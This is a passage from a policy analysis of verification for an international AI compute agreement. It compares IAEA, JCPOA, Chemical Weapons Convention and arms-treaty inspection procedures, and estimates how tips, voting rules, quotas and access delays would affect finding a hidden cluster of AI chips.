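On May 31, 2025, less than two weeks before the Board found Iran in non-compliance, the IAEA combined its findings in a report. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the report's main conclusion, that three sites and possibly others had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. Albright and colleagues identify the three as Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan. The IAEA thinks Iran then kept material or equipment from that program at Turquzabad.

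| Site | What the IAEA thinks Iran did there | Status of the IAEA's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Used uranium metal in 2003 to make neutron sources for explosive tests | No longer outstanding since 2022 |
| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant for uranium conversion from 1999 to 2003 | Unresolved |
| Marivan | Ran explosive tests in 2003, four of them with full-scale implosion systems | No longer outstanding since 2023 |
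| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018 | Unresolved |

Iran had not cleared itself on the issues that the IAEA called "no longer outstanding". *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) explains that the IAEA stopped pursuing Lavisan-Shian because more work was unlikely to help. Iran was providing little information and had leveled the site, and nearly twenty years had passed. At Marivan, one of the three places where uranium was found, Iran said that another country's mine and chemical laboratory had left it there. The IAEA called this "possible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. The agency still thinks that Iran planned to use nuclear material at the site.

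In its reply, the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran (2025) called the evidence "fabricated data" from Israel and said that Iran's security services had recently found new clues of sabotage. It also pointed out that the IAEA had no credible indications that an undeclared program of this kind was still running. The archive material was good evidence of activities in 2003 but much weaker evidence of what Iran was doing in 2025.

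### What Iran's objection gets right

Iran set out its case most fully in its *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020). It argued that the IAEA had relied on copies of papers that were neither authentic nor related to any open source, and warned of an "endless process" of answering thousands of pages of false allegations.

Part of this is a fair warning about fishing, where a government makes requests to see what inspectors find rather than to test a well-founded suspicion. Raising a question takes the accuser little effort, but the accused state can need months to answer it and may have to reveal things it has a right to keep secret. Kamalvandi quotes a Russian official who warned that intelligence services might use the IAEA to check their own information. The services would learn something even from a visit that found nothing. Iran could also point out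 that the archive came from a country widely believed to have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

Forgery is also a risk, because a document is much easier to fake than a building. The risk is greater when the inspectorate has to keep its evidence secret, since the accused state may be the only party that could spot the mistake.

Iran's legal arguments are weaker. Kamalvandi maintains that the IAEA can ask Iran to clarify only what Iran has reported. On that reading, a state could avoid questions about a site by never declaring it. Iran also argued that Israel, which hasn't joined the NPT, cannot use the treaty against a member. But the IAEA was using its own rights under agreements that Iran had accepted, and those rights don't depend on who supplied the tip.

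The IAEA says it corroborates all information through the same process for every state. It also limited its questions to nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* cites this limit in rejecting Iran's claim that the agency had reopened the weapons investigation closed in 2015. The agency was trying to account for uranium, which it has to do no matter how old the uranium is.

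The agency's best answer to doubts about a rival's tip is its own samples, since no intelligence service supplied them. Iran tries to get around this by suggesting that a saboteur planted the uranium. That is conceivable, because uranium particles are tiny and someone could carry them in. But the saboteur would have had to put several kinds of uranium at Turquzabad and leave other traces at Varamin that fit the suspected movement of containers between the two sites.

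Planting this kind of evidence would be much harder with AI hardware. A rival could forge an invoice for 10,000 H100s, but it couldn't smuggle the chips and their cooling plant onto another country's army base. False evidence could therefore lead to an unjustified inspection, but that inspection would be unlikely to produce a false finding.

### Handling a tip about hidden chips

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the IAEA's information into what a state reports about itself, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, satellite images and information that states volunteer about one another. The agency's analysts compare the three. An AI inspectorate could do the same with a state's chip register, inspectors' counts in declared data centers, and outside evidence such as shipping records and tips.

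Krawec reviews 24 of the IAEA's tools and considers a public database of open-source information one of the easiest to copy. Software adds new material to the IAEA's own database twice a day, and analysts check it. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's consent. Mandatory hardware inventories would be much harder to introduce, because no international body yet has the power to demand them.

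The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would explicitly accommodate intelligence gathering by member states, especially the United States and China. That would make Iran's argument about espionage harder for a state to repeat. But the two governments with the most intelligence on each other would also have the most to gain from a false or exaggerated tip, so the inspectorate would need rules for handling the intelligence they supplied.

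The IAEA's practice suggests that an inspectorate should look for independent corroboration of a tip, ask the state for an explanation before demanding entry, disclose enough to justify its request, and protect its sources. These rules partly conflict, and how badly depends on where the tip comes from.

Evidence from a chip-smuggling case is the easiest to disclose. Prosecutors can put invoices, serial numbers and the names of shell companies on the public record, and the inspectorate can compare the serial numbers with the state's register. If a number is missing, the inspectorate can ask about that specific chip, and the state can answer by producing it. But such cases often establish only that a shipment reached a middleman, and the chips may have been resold several times since.

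A whistleblower's tip is riskier to disclose, because a detailed access request can identify the person, especially if only thirty people have been inside the hall. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by using the tip to decide where to look and then basing its request on satellite images or purchase records. The IAEA did something similar in May 2020, when it added open-source information to its case.

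Signals intelligence is even harder to use openly. If a government reveals that it intercepted a message about a delivery of servers, the other side may change how it communicates, and the government may lose the source. It may therefore give the inspectorate a location without an explanation. The inspectorate should treat such a tip as a reason to look for other evidence. If it demanded entry on the tip alone, it would repeat the problem of the "alleged studies" dispute, in which Iran could not see much of the evidence it was supposed to rebut.

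Whoever supplies the information also has to trust the inspectorate to keep it secret. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained its confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. A similar leak from an AI inspectorate could endanger an informant and allow the inspected state to empty the suspected building before inspectors arrive.

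Asking for an explanation first is the hardest of these practices to carry over to AI inspections. It is fair to the state, and in Iran it sometimes exposed a false answer, but it also warns the state of inspectors' suspicions. The IAEA saw demolition begin at Marivan immediately after it told Iran what the Turquzabad samples contained, and before the agency had sent its letter about Marivan. Uranium particles survived the clean-up, but an owner who moves chips out of a data hall may leave no comparable trace. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could ask for the explanation during the notice period for a visit, so that a slow answer would not delay entry.

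### One hidden site among 10,000 buildings

Corroboration matters partly because hidden sites are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold a large cluster, and exactly one does. Analysts have a sign, such as unusual cooling equipment, that appears at 95 percent of hidden sites and 1 percent of innocent buildings. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how accurate such signs are for secret AI data centers.

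If 1 percent of innocent buildings show the sign, 9,999 of them will produce about 100 false alarms. Even if the hidden site is also on the list, each listed building has only about a 1 percent chance of being the right one. Suppose analysts then check the listed buildings for a second, independent sign, perhaps in purchase records, that appears at 80 percent of hidden sites and 5 percent of innocent ones.

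| Evidence | Chance that the hidden site is on the list | Innocent buildings on the list | Chance that a listed building is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 9,999 | 0.01 percent |
| First sign | 95 percent | About 100 | About 1 percent |
| Both signs | 76 percent | About 5 | About 13 percent |

The inspectorate now has about six buildings to visit, which is manageable even if the agreement caps annual visits. Nearly all of them will contain no undeclared data center. If a hidden site does exist, there is a 24 percent chance that it is no longer on the list, so finding nothing at all six buildings would not prove that there is no such site.

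The second sign helps this much only if it is independent of the first. Cooling equipment and electricity use are not independent, because an innocent computer center has plenty of both. If half of the 100 false alarms also showed the second sign, about 50 innocent buildings would remain, and each listed building would have only a 1.5 percent chance of being an undeclared AI data center.

A tip can help much more than another sign of the same kind. If an informant narrows the search to 100 buildings and such informants are right half the time, a building in that group that shows both signs has an 88 percent chance of being the hidden site. If such informants were right only one time in 20, the chance would still be 43 percent. An inspectorate can therefore benefit from a tip without trusting the informant much, and it would lose a lot of useful information if it excluded all intelligence,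 as Iran wanted.

These figures assume that the informant didn't choose the buildings because of the signs. A rival that wanted to see inside a military computer center could pick one with a large cooling plant and submit a tip about hidden AI chips. The satellite images would seem to confirm the tip, even though the rival had used the same images to choose the building. Before requesting a visit to the hall on the army base, the inspectorate should therefore ask for evidence that the images couldn't have supplied, such as serial numbers from a diverted shipment, and check it with the seller.

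## Who can order an inspection and who can block it

Once the requesting state has evidence of AI chips in the hall on the army base, someone has to decide whether to send inspectors there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data center inspections among the methods that work only if the suspected country grants access. It leaves open how an international AI institution would make such decisions and how countries would share power in it. The table compares the rules in three earlier agreements with those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

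| Procedure | Who can ask for a visit | Who decides | Can the inspected state block it with its own vote? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | A majority of the Board can declare access essential | No | North Korea refused in 1993 |
| JCPOA access dispute | The IAEA | Five of the eight members of a joint commission | No | Never used |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | The visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it | No, it cannot vote | No known request |
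| Draft AI treaty | Any member state | All members of the Executive Council | Yes, if it sits on the council | Not in force |

### North Korea in 1993

If a state refuses a special inspection, the IAEA's 35-state Board can declare access essential and urgent. The state must then grant access without delay, even if it is still disputing the request.

In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear center that looked like nuclear waste stores, and samples from them might have resolved the discrepancy. North Korea said both were military sites unconnected with its nuclear program.

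Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of the two sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. The Board looked at the satellite images in a closed session and gave North Korea a month to let the inspectors in. On March 12, North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. The Board then found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and four abstentions, and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Security Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 1994, the United States negotiated a deal that froze the plutonium program and put off the inspection for years, and the inspection never took place.

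Under the voting rule, China could not block the finding of non-compliance, which it opposed. But the Board could only establish that North Korea had to open the sites, and North Korea preferred to leave the treaty. The pressure that followed helped bring about the freeze, so the request had some effect even though inspectors never got in.

The North Korean case probably helps explain why the IAEA never called for a special inspection in Iran. If Iran had also responded by leaving the NPT, the agency would have lost its routine inspections of the declared enrichment plants, which were worth more than a visit to one building. For much of the dispute, the agency could also request access under the Additional Protocol, which was less confrontational. Iran no longer applied the Protocol by 2012, when the agency asked to see a building at Parchin. But by then the Board had already reported Iran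 to the Security Council and had little left to threaten it with.

### Five votes out of eight

The JCPOA's negotiators tried to prevent Iran and its friends from blocking inspections. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access to an undeclared site, the question went to a joint commission with eight members: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Five votes were enough to decide what Iran had to do, so Iran, China and Russia could not block a decision that the other five members supported.

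This only worked if all five stayed in the deal and voted together. When the United States left in May 2018, the Western side had four votes and would have needed China or Russia to reach five. Together, those two countries could now block an inspection, which they couldn't do before, even though the voting rule hadn't changed.

Although the commission never voted on access, it shows that the outcome under a majority rule depends on who holds the seats, and that a government can change the balance of votes by leaving. The commission also relied on a group of countries that largely agreed with one another and outnumbered the inspected state's supporters. An agreement between the United States and China would have no such group unless other countries joined its council.

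### The Chemical Weapons Convention's reversed vote

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a request for a challenge inspection goes to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, and to its Executive Council. The head checks that the request is complete, chooses the team and starts preparing. The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

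Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, because the rule requires three-quarters of all 41 council members, not just of those voting. The requesting state and the inspected state may not take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can prevent the council from stopping the inspection by not voting against it, even if they are absent.

An expert workshop in 2002 worked through a hypothetical inspection request. The United States asks at 7:45 on a Monday morning for an inspection of a chemical complex, and the council has until 7:45 that evening to block it. The council meets at one o'clock but can't find enough votes to stop the inspection. The inspectors prepare throughout the day while the council decides.

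The rule also guards against a council that avoids decisions, because an inspection goes ahead if the council does nothing. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how the OPCW's council worked almost entirely by consensus for its first 15 years, although the treaty let it vote. The council delayed or dropped decisions when members disagreed, which one observer called a "culture of deferral". Under most voting rules, a council like that would never approve a contested inspection.

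### Why nobody has asked

No member state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. In July 2025, the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) was still briefing the council on its staff's readiness to carry one out.

Tucker (2002) notes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the report of the expert workshop, that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty without ever requesting an inspection. Cuba had made accusations about the American base at Guantanamo Bay. Tucker expected any government considering a request to weigh the politics of the moment, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. An inspection could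 also easily end without a clear answer. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies, which the accused government could dispute.

The best test came in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American military strikes. Other members soon doubted that it had declared everything. By then, the OPCW's Executive Council had adopted a special rule for Syria that went further than the convention. It required inspectors to visit any site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian chemical weapons program, unless the OPCW's head considered the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The council had no power to stop such a visit.

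No state used the special rule either. Trapp thinks governments saw too much political risk in the formal procedures, and that a failed attempt could have damaged those procedures. The OPCW instead set up two teams with Syria's consent, one to investigate reported attacks and one to check the declaration. The member states had not negotiated terms of reference for the teams, so the teams depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. This left them open to accusations of bias.

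The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating without anyone knowing. But a threat that no government carries out for decades becomes less believable, and some officials already worried about this in 2002. The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged member states to set a precedent by requesting an inspection. Removing the veto was evidently not enough to get governments to use the procedure, because a request was still a public accusation that might fail.

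### Consensus in the draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues say they modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their voting rule is the opposite of the convention's. Any party may request a visit based on credible information, and the Executive Council must then approve it by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either can block a visit. The technical body of their proposed treaty cannot send a team on its own authority, because each council member can also veto its decisions.

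Suppose the army base is in China and the United States asks for a visit. The draft does not require China to abstain, so China can vote against the inspection of its own base. The United States could do the same for a base in Nevada. The duty to admit inspectors begins only when the council calls for the inspection, so a state that votes no has not refused access or broken any rule. Baker and colleagues' idea of treating non-cooperation as a violation would not help, since the request would fail before the state had any duty to cooperate.

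If the base is in a third country, that country has no vote unless it has joined the council. The visit goes ahead if the United States and China both want it, and either can block it to protect an ally. The draft would therefore be stricter for most countries than for the two that own the most AI chips.

Two other provisions give the inspected state more control. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, whereas the OPCW's head chooses the team for a chemical weapons inspection. The technical body would keep lists of approved people, which should prevent long arguments over names after each request. However, the draft has no rule for a state that withdraws its approval at the last minute. The draft also caps inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory, and the council can change that number only by consensus.

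One argument for the consensus rule is that the United States and China might not join without it, and an agreement with a veto could still bring most of the world's AI chips under monitoring. A formal veto also changes less than it seems to, since nobody can force their way into an American or Chinese army base. Both countries would also have their own intelligence and everything the technical body learns, so neither would depend on the council to find out that something was wrong.

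A veto might itself be evidence of cheating, depending on how often innocent states use it. Take the earlier example of a building that showed two suspicious signs and had a 13 percent chance of being a hidden AI data center, and assume that a cheating state always vetoes. If innocent states veto half of all requests to see their military sites, a veto raises that chance to only 23 percent. If they veto one request in ten, it rises to 60 percent. These rates are invented, but they show the problem with the consensus rule. Armies dislike visitors, so letting them refuse without giving a reason would make innocent vetoes common and a veto weaker evidence of cheating.

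### Two equals with nobody above them

The biggest difference from Iran's case is political. The Security Council stood behind the IAEA. Iran had no veto there, and all five permanent members took part in the nuclear talks. Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. Iran still delayed access for years, even though it was negotiating with countries that could make it poorer and could offer relief in return.

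The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, and either can veto a resolution against itself. They can hurt each other's economies, but neither can assemble a coalition like the one Iran faced. A powerful ally can also stop an investigation. When UN and OPCW investigators began to blame Syrian forces for chemical attacks, Russia repeatedly vetoed Security Council attempts to extend their mandate, as Trapp recounts.

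Whether two equally matched countries want inspections depends on how they see the AI race. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let each other check. Both could gain from the early warning if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a big enough lead could bring lasting dominance, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring that helps its rival catch up, and it would be the more likely of the two to insist on a veto.

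One advantage of equality is that both sides can inspect. Iran could not ask to visit an American laboratory in exchange for opening Marivan. The United States and the Soviet Union could make that sort of exchange, and did, without a council. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, each side could carry out 20 inspections a year for the first three years, and fewer after that. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 a year. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections under New START before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

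These visits needed no vote and implied no accusation, because each side expected the other to use its yearly quota. That is a hopeful precedent for an AI agreement, but the quotas covered only sites on agreed lists, not other buildings that aroused suspicion. And in August 2022, with relations at their worst in decades, Russia barred American inspectors from its sites.

### Three visits or seven

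Parties that set a quota on inspections must agree on how many are enough. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some tremors would need an on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

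Daley argues that each government chose its number by judging how much uncertainty it could live with, not by technical calculation, and the Soviet Union saw every extra visit as another chance for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Better instruments could have reduced the number of suspicious tremors, but they would not necessarily have settled the dispute over the number of inspections, because each government would still have had to decide how many tremors to leave unexplained.

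The same is true of AI. The earlier example of one hidden site among 10,000 buildings gives a rough idea of what a quota can achieve. One suspicious sign narrowed the list to about 101 buildings, and two narrowed it to about six. The table shows the chance of finding the hidden site within a year if inspectors choose at random from the list, recognize an AI cluster when they see one, and arrive before the owner can move it.

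| Visits per year | List based on one sign | List based on two signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 percent | 38 percent |
| 7 | 7 percent | 76 percent |
| 20 | 19 percent | 76 percent |

Good information matters more than a large quota of visits. Seven visits do as well as 20 when inspectors have two independent signs, because they run out of buildings to check, but with only one sign even 20 visits would probably miss the site. The calculation doesn't show whether a 76 percent chance of finding the site is good enough. A government that fears a rival could gain a decisive lead from one hidden cluster may want a much higher chance, while an army with secrets to protect may find seven visits too many.

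The draft treaty limits visits to a total of 20 for each territory, regardless of which state requests them. If requests were granted automatically, a country friendly to the inspected state could use up the quota by asking to see harmless warehouses. Giving each requesting state its own allowance would avoid this, but the inspected state could still waste its rival's visits by putting oversized cooling plants next to ordinary buildings.

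### Rules for the army base

With an automatic right, the requesting state would send its evidence about the base to the inspectorate, which would check that the request was complete and send a team. The quota would discourage states from requesting inspections without a real suspicion, because they would then have fewer visits left for when they had one. An intelligence service might still gladly use one of seven visits to look inside a military computer center, so the agreement would have to rely on limits on what inspectors may see there.

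Majority voting would need a bigger council, because with only the United States and China as members, either could still block an inspection. The new members would decide whether inspectors could enter American and Chinese bases, and both governments would press them hard before every vote. It is difficult to imagine either government accepting this. Even if both did, a majority that seemed safe could disappear quickly, as it did on the JCPOA's commission.

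If the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule applied to a council of only the United States and China, both would have to stand aside as parties to the dispute. Nobody would be left to vote, so every request would go ahead. In a council of 15, stopping a visit would take 12 votes from the 13 members not involved, so the council would block very little except requests that almost everyone considered abusive.

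An automatic right to inspect, with a quota for each requesting state, seems the best fit for the army base, perhaps with a blocking vote of this kind if the council grows. Because it relies on reciprocity between the United States and China, it does not need a higher authority, which they lack. States might also be more willing to use it than the challenge inspections for chemical weapons, which none has ever requested, because a request is less of an accusation when a government makes them every year. Its weakness is that both countries would have to open undeclared military buildings on demand, which the American and Soviet quotas never required.

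If countries insisted on a veto over inspections, the agreement could limit each country to perhaps two vetoes a year, and the inspectorate would tell all members about each one. A country that used both to block inspections of the same data hall would have to accept a third request that year. The owner could still move the chips before then.

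## How much delay an inspection can survive

A state can agree to an inspection and still put it off until the evidence is gone. In Iran, this worked only at some sites. Inspectors found uranium in one workshop after months of renovation, found none at a site where Iran had torn down the buildings, and never established what had happened at a third. The outcome depended largely on how hard the evidence was to remove, and chips are much easier to remove than uranium dust.

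### A renovated workshop and a razed site

Kalaye Electric made centrifuge parts in a workshop in Tehran. The IAEA (2003) reported that Iran admitted this in early 2003 but denied using nuclear material there or anywhere else in its centrifuge program. Iran had no duty to declare a workshop that only made parts, so the IAEA had to ask Iran to grant access as a gesture of openness. Inspectors visited in March but could not take samples. In July, Iran again refused sampling and said it needed time to propose a comprehensive solution to all the questions about enrichment. It gave in a month later, and inspectors took samples between August 9 and 12.

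By then the workshop looked very different. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) warned that the work might affect the accuracy of the samples. That November, the IAEA reported that the samples still contained particles of both high-enriched and low-enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Iran had admitted in October to testing centrifuges there with uranium gas. Much of the enriched uranium turned out to have arrived on second-hand imported parts, but Iran's original statement was still false.

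Inspectors look for uranium by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories then search for particles too small to see. These particles settle in cracks, ducts and corners. Inspectors need only a few, so someone renovating a building to hide the uranium has to remove nearly all of them.

At Lavisan-Shian, Iran tore down buildings and scraped away earth before inspectors arrived in 2004, and their samples contained no nuclear material. Open Briefing's *Recent nuclear-related developments at the Parchin military complex, Iran* (2012) quotes the IAEA's warning at the time that the razing would make detection in soil "very difficult". In SIPRI's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer who twice led the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, explains that the natural uranium in all soil can hide a tiny trace left by human activity.

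Rubble from the buildings might have been more useful, because it included the inside walls and floors. The IAEA asked to sample it, and Iran refused (Albright and Stricker 2012, *Time for Action on Iran at IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). The agency therefore had no samples to confirm its later conclusion that Iran had used uranium metal there, which probably makes this the most successful of Iran's clean-ups.

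### Parchin

Parchin is a military explosives complex about 30 kilometers southeast of Tehran, with hundreds of buildings spread over some 40 square kilometers. Inspectors made two limited visits in 2005. Iran gave them partial access in January, and in November they took samples in the southwest of the complex. They did not ask on either visit to see the building that later became the center of the dispute.

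The IAEA described that building in its November 2011 annex. Member states had told it that Iran installed a large steel cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder appeared to match a design for a chamber that could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosives. Iran could have used such a chamber for hydrodynamic tests, in which explosives compress a mock bomb core, often made of natural uranium. According to this information, the building was in use until late 2003.

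The IAEA asked to visit Parchin in late January 2012 and again on February 20 and 21, and Iran refused both times (IAEA, 2012). Iran first wanted an agreement covering the whole investigation that would permanently close each question once it was answered. The IAEA wanted to be able to reopen a question if new evidence appeared.

In the seven years before the request, satellite images had shown almost no activity around the building. On April 9, 2012, they showed a stream of liquid coming from the building or right beside it. By late May, Iran had demolished smaller structures nearby and begun moving earth, and by July the earthworks covered about 25 hectares. In August, pink material covered the main building and one of its neighbors, and by November both had new roofs. The IAEA counted five demolished buildings or structures and reported that the fences, power lines and paved roads were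 gone. Iran later repaved part of the site.

Amano and the head of the IAEA's safeguards department entered the building on September 20, 2015, more than three and a half years after the first request. They found no chamber or related equipment, but they saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. Iranians took the samples, under arrangements that the IAEA said guaranteed where the samples came from and who had handled them.

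The results left both sides' accounts unproven. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained none of the compounds that inspectors would expect after long storage. They did contain two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, but these were too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Iran also produced an aerial photograph to challenge the IAEA's satellite images. The IAEA then obtained more images from 2000, which supported the presence of a large cylinder.

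In its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (December 2015), the IAEA said that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. It also concluded that Iran's work at the site since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to carry out effective verification.

### Other explanations for the work at Parchin

Some experts thought Iran was not cleaning up at all. Kelley (2012), in *Kelley on Parchin*, pointed out that nearly all the earth-moving in the early images was outside the suspect site's fence, and that the ground next to the building, where contamination was most likely, was untouched. He thought the work looked like preparation for a new structure. In a later article for SIPRI, he added that the ground to the west remained almost undisturbed even after the larger earthworks. He identified the pink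 material as ordinary insulation and could find only one demolished outbuilding, not five.

In *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, Kelley (2015) doubted that the chamber had ever existed. He estimated that it would have weighed about 200 tonnes and the reinforced concrete around it another 700. Removing them would have meant breaking up the concrete, cutting up the steel and trucking everything away, while satellites could photograph the building several times a day. Nobody had reported such work. He thought Iran was most likely testing the IAEA by making suspicious changes and watching what evidence the agency could produce.

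In IPS's *Changes at Parchin Suggest an Iranian Bargaining Ploy* (2012), the journalist Gareth Porter suggested that Iran was instead using visible activity at Parchin to make a visit seem more urgent, which would strengthen its main bargaining chip, access to the site. Porter noted that Iran had left rubble in the open and moved soil only a few hundred feet, which would have made sampling easy. One nuclear scientist told him that the activity looked as if it was meant to be seen by satellite.

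*Activity at Parchin Explosive Testing Site Continues* (Albright and Avagyan, 2012) defended the simpler explanation, describing how Iran could grind down the surfaces inside the building, collect the dust, wash everything and repaint. Washing might spread contamination outside, which would explain why Iran was also removing soil. An image from June 21, twelve days after Porter's article, showed that the debris from one of the demolished buildings was gone, so at least that part of his argument no longer held.

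Kelley's point about the chamber's weight is harder to answer, but it mainly counts against a removal in 2012 or later. The building had supposedly gone out of use in late 2003, and the quiet period the IAEA described began only in February 2005. Iran could have removed the chamber between those dates. Kelley also conceded that the refurbishment might have included cleaning the inside of the building, which satellites could not have seen.

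The images could not show what Iran intended. Even if it was only renovating or bargaining, it destroyed whatever evidence might have cleared it. An agreement therefore shouldn't require inspectors to prove a motive. It could instead forbid any construction, demolition or removal at a site from the moment the state receives a request for access.

### The 24-day clock

The JCPOA's negotiators tried to prevent another delay as long as the one at Parchin, which was still going on when they finished. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, adopted in July 2015, sets out their procedure. The IAEA first tells Iran why it is concerned about an undeclared place and asks for an explanation. If the explanation is inadequate, the agency can request access in writing. Iran and the IAEA must agree within 14 days of that request on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they fail, the joint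 commission has 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran has 3 days to do it.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts this procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that some had expected from the deal. A reader's letter in The Washington Times (2015) argued that even 24 days understated the delay, because the first exchange of questions and explanations has no deadline and could take months. Supporters emphasized the consequences of missing the final deadline. NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal* points out that Iran would then be in clear violation, and the United States could restore sanctions.

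For work with uranium, 24 days was probably short enough in most cases. Inspectors found uranium particles at Kalaye Electric about five months after their first visit, and at Turquzabad after Iran had emptied the warehouse. In 2008 they found particles in Syria at the site of a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed and Syria had then bulldozed. Inspectors would be less likely to find traces of a small experiment in a single room, because 24 days is long enough to strip the room to its concrete.

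However, the JCPOA also banned several kinds of weapons work that need no uranium. It barred Iran from simulating nuclear explosions on computers, and from developing certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras without approval. Iran could remove a camera by van in an afternoon and leave no particles for inspectors to find.

The ban on simulations is the closest the JCPOA came to regulating computing. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had modeled nuclear explosive devices on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It relied on information from member states and on similarities between that information and papers Iranian scientists had published. No inspection of a computer contributed to the finding. The time allowed before inspectors got access made little difference for this kind of activity, because the IAEA's evidence had never been at a site.

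### What a cluster can compute during the delay

A delay could give a hidden AI cluster time to finish a banned training run. To estimate how much it could do, assume that the hall on the army base has 10,000 H100s, that each can perform 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, and that the training run achieves 40 percent of that speed:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

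At that rate, the cluster reaches the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.9 days. Scher and colleagues assumed a faster rate and got 28 hours, so the owner would need between one and three days.

Under the slower assumptions, the cluster could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 24 days, which is eight times the limit and about twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. A delay as long as the one at Kalaye Electric would allow roughly 50 times the limit, and one as long as Parchin's would allow about 450 times.

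The extra training done during a few days' delay matters less than these figures suggest, though, because the hall may have been running for months by the time anyone requests an inspection. Six months of computation comes to about 62 times the limit, and one more day adds only a third of 10^24 FLOP. Shortening the deadline from five days to one would prevent little training, but it could determine whether the chips are still in the building when inspectors arrive.

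### Emptying the hall

H100s often come in servers of eight, so 10,000 of them would fill 1,250 servers. Nvidia lists its eight-chip server, the DGX H100, at 130 kilograms. At that weight, the servers would total about 163 tonnes, not counting racks and cables. Nine trucks carrying 20 tonnes each could take them away, or eleven with the added weight of proper packaging.

Suppose a crew of two needs half an hour to disconnect a server and load it. That figure is a guess, but a careful owner could rehearse the work. The job would then take 625 crew-hours, so 26 crews could finish in a day, and an army base could easily supply the 52 people. At Parchin, by contrast, Kelley's estimate implied breaking up and removing 900 tonnes of concrete and steel. Satellite images would probably show months of demolition, but they could miss eleven trucks leaving on a cloudy night. Even a clear image of the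 trucks would not show what was in them.

The trained model is far easier to move than the chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a single drive. The files needed to resume an unfinished training run are several times larger but still fit on a few drives. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the owner could send the model off-site in under half an hour without anyone passing through the gate. Erasing it is even faster if the drives are encrypted, because the owner only has to destroy the key.

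The transformers, chillers, pipes and heavy cabling take much longer to remove, and some of them stand outside where satellites can see them. They would probably still be there after 24 hours, and many of them after 24 days if the owner wanted to avoid attention. But inspectors could learn only the hall's capacity from them, not how it had been used.

Moving the chips would also delay the owner's work, because chips in a truck can't train anything. Unless the army had another hall ready with 10 megawatts of power and cooling, it would have to stop its project for weeks or months. A request could therefore disrupt a violation even if inspectors found an empty room. Baker and colleagues recommend combining inspections with satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones. If the hall went cold a few hours after the request arrived, the requesting state would at least know that something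 had changed.

### Twenty-four hours or five days

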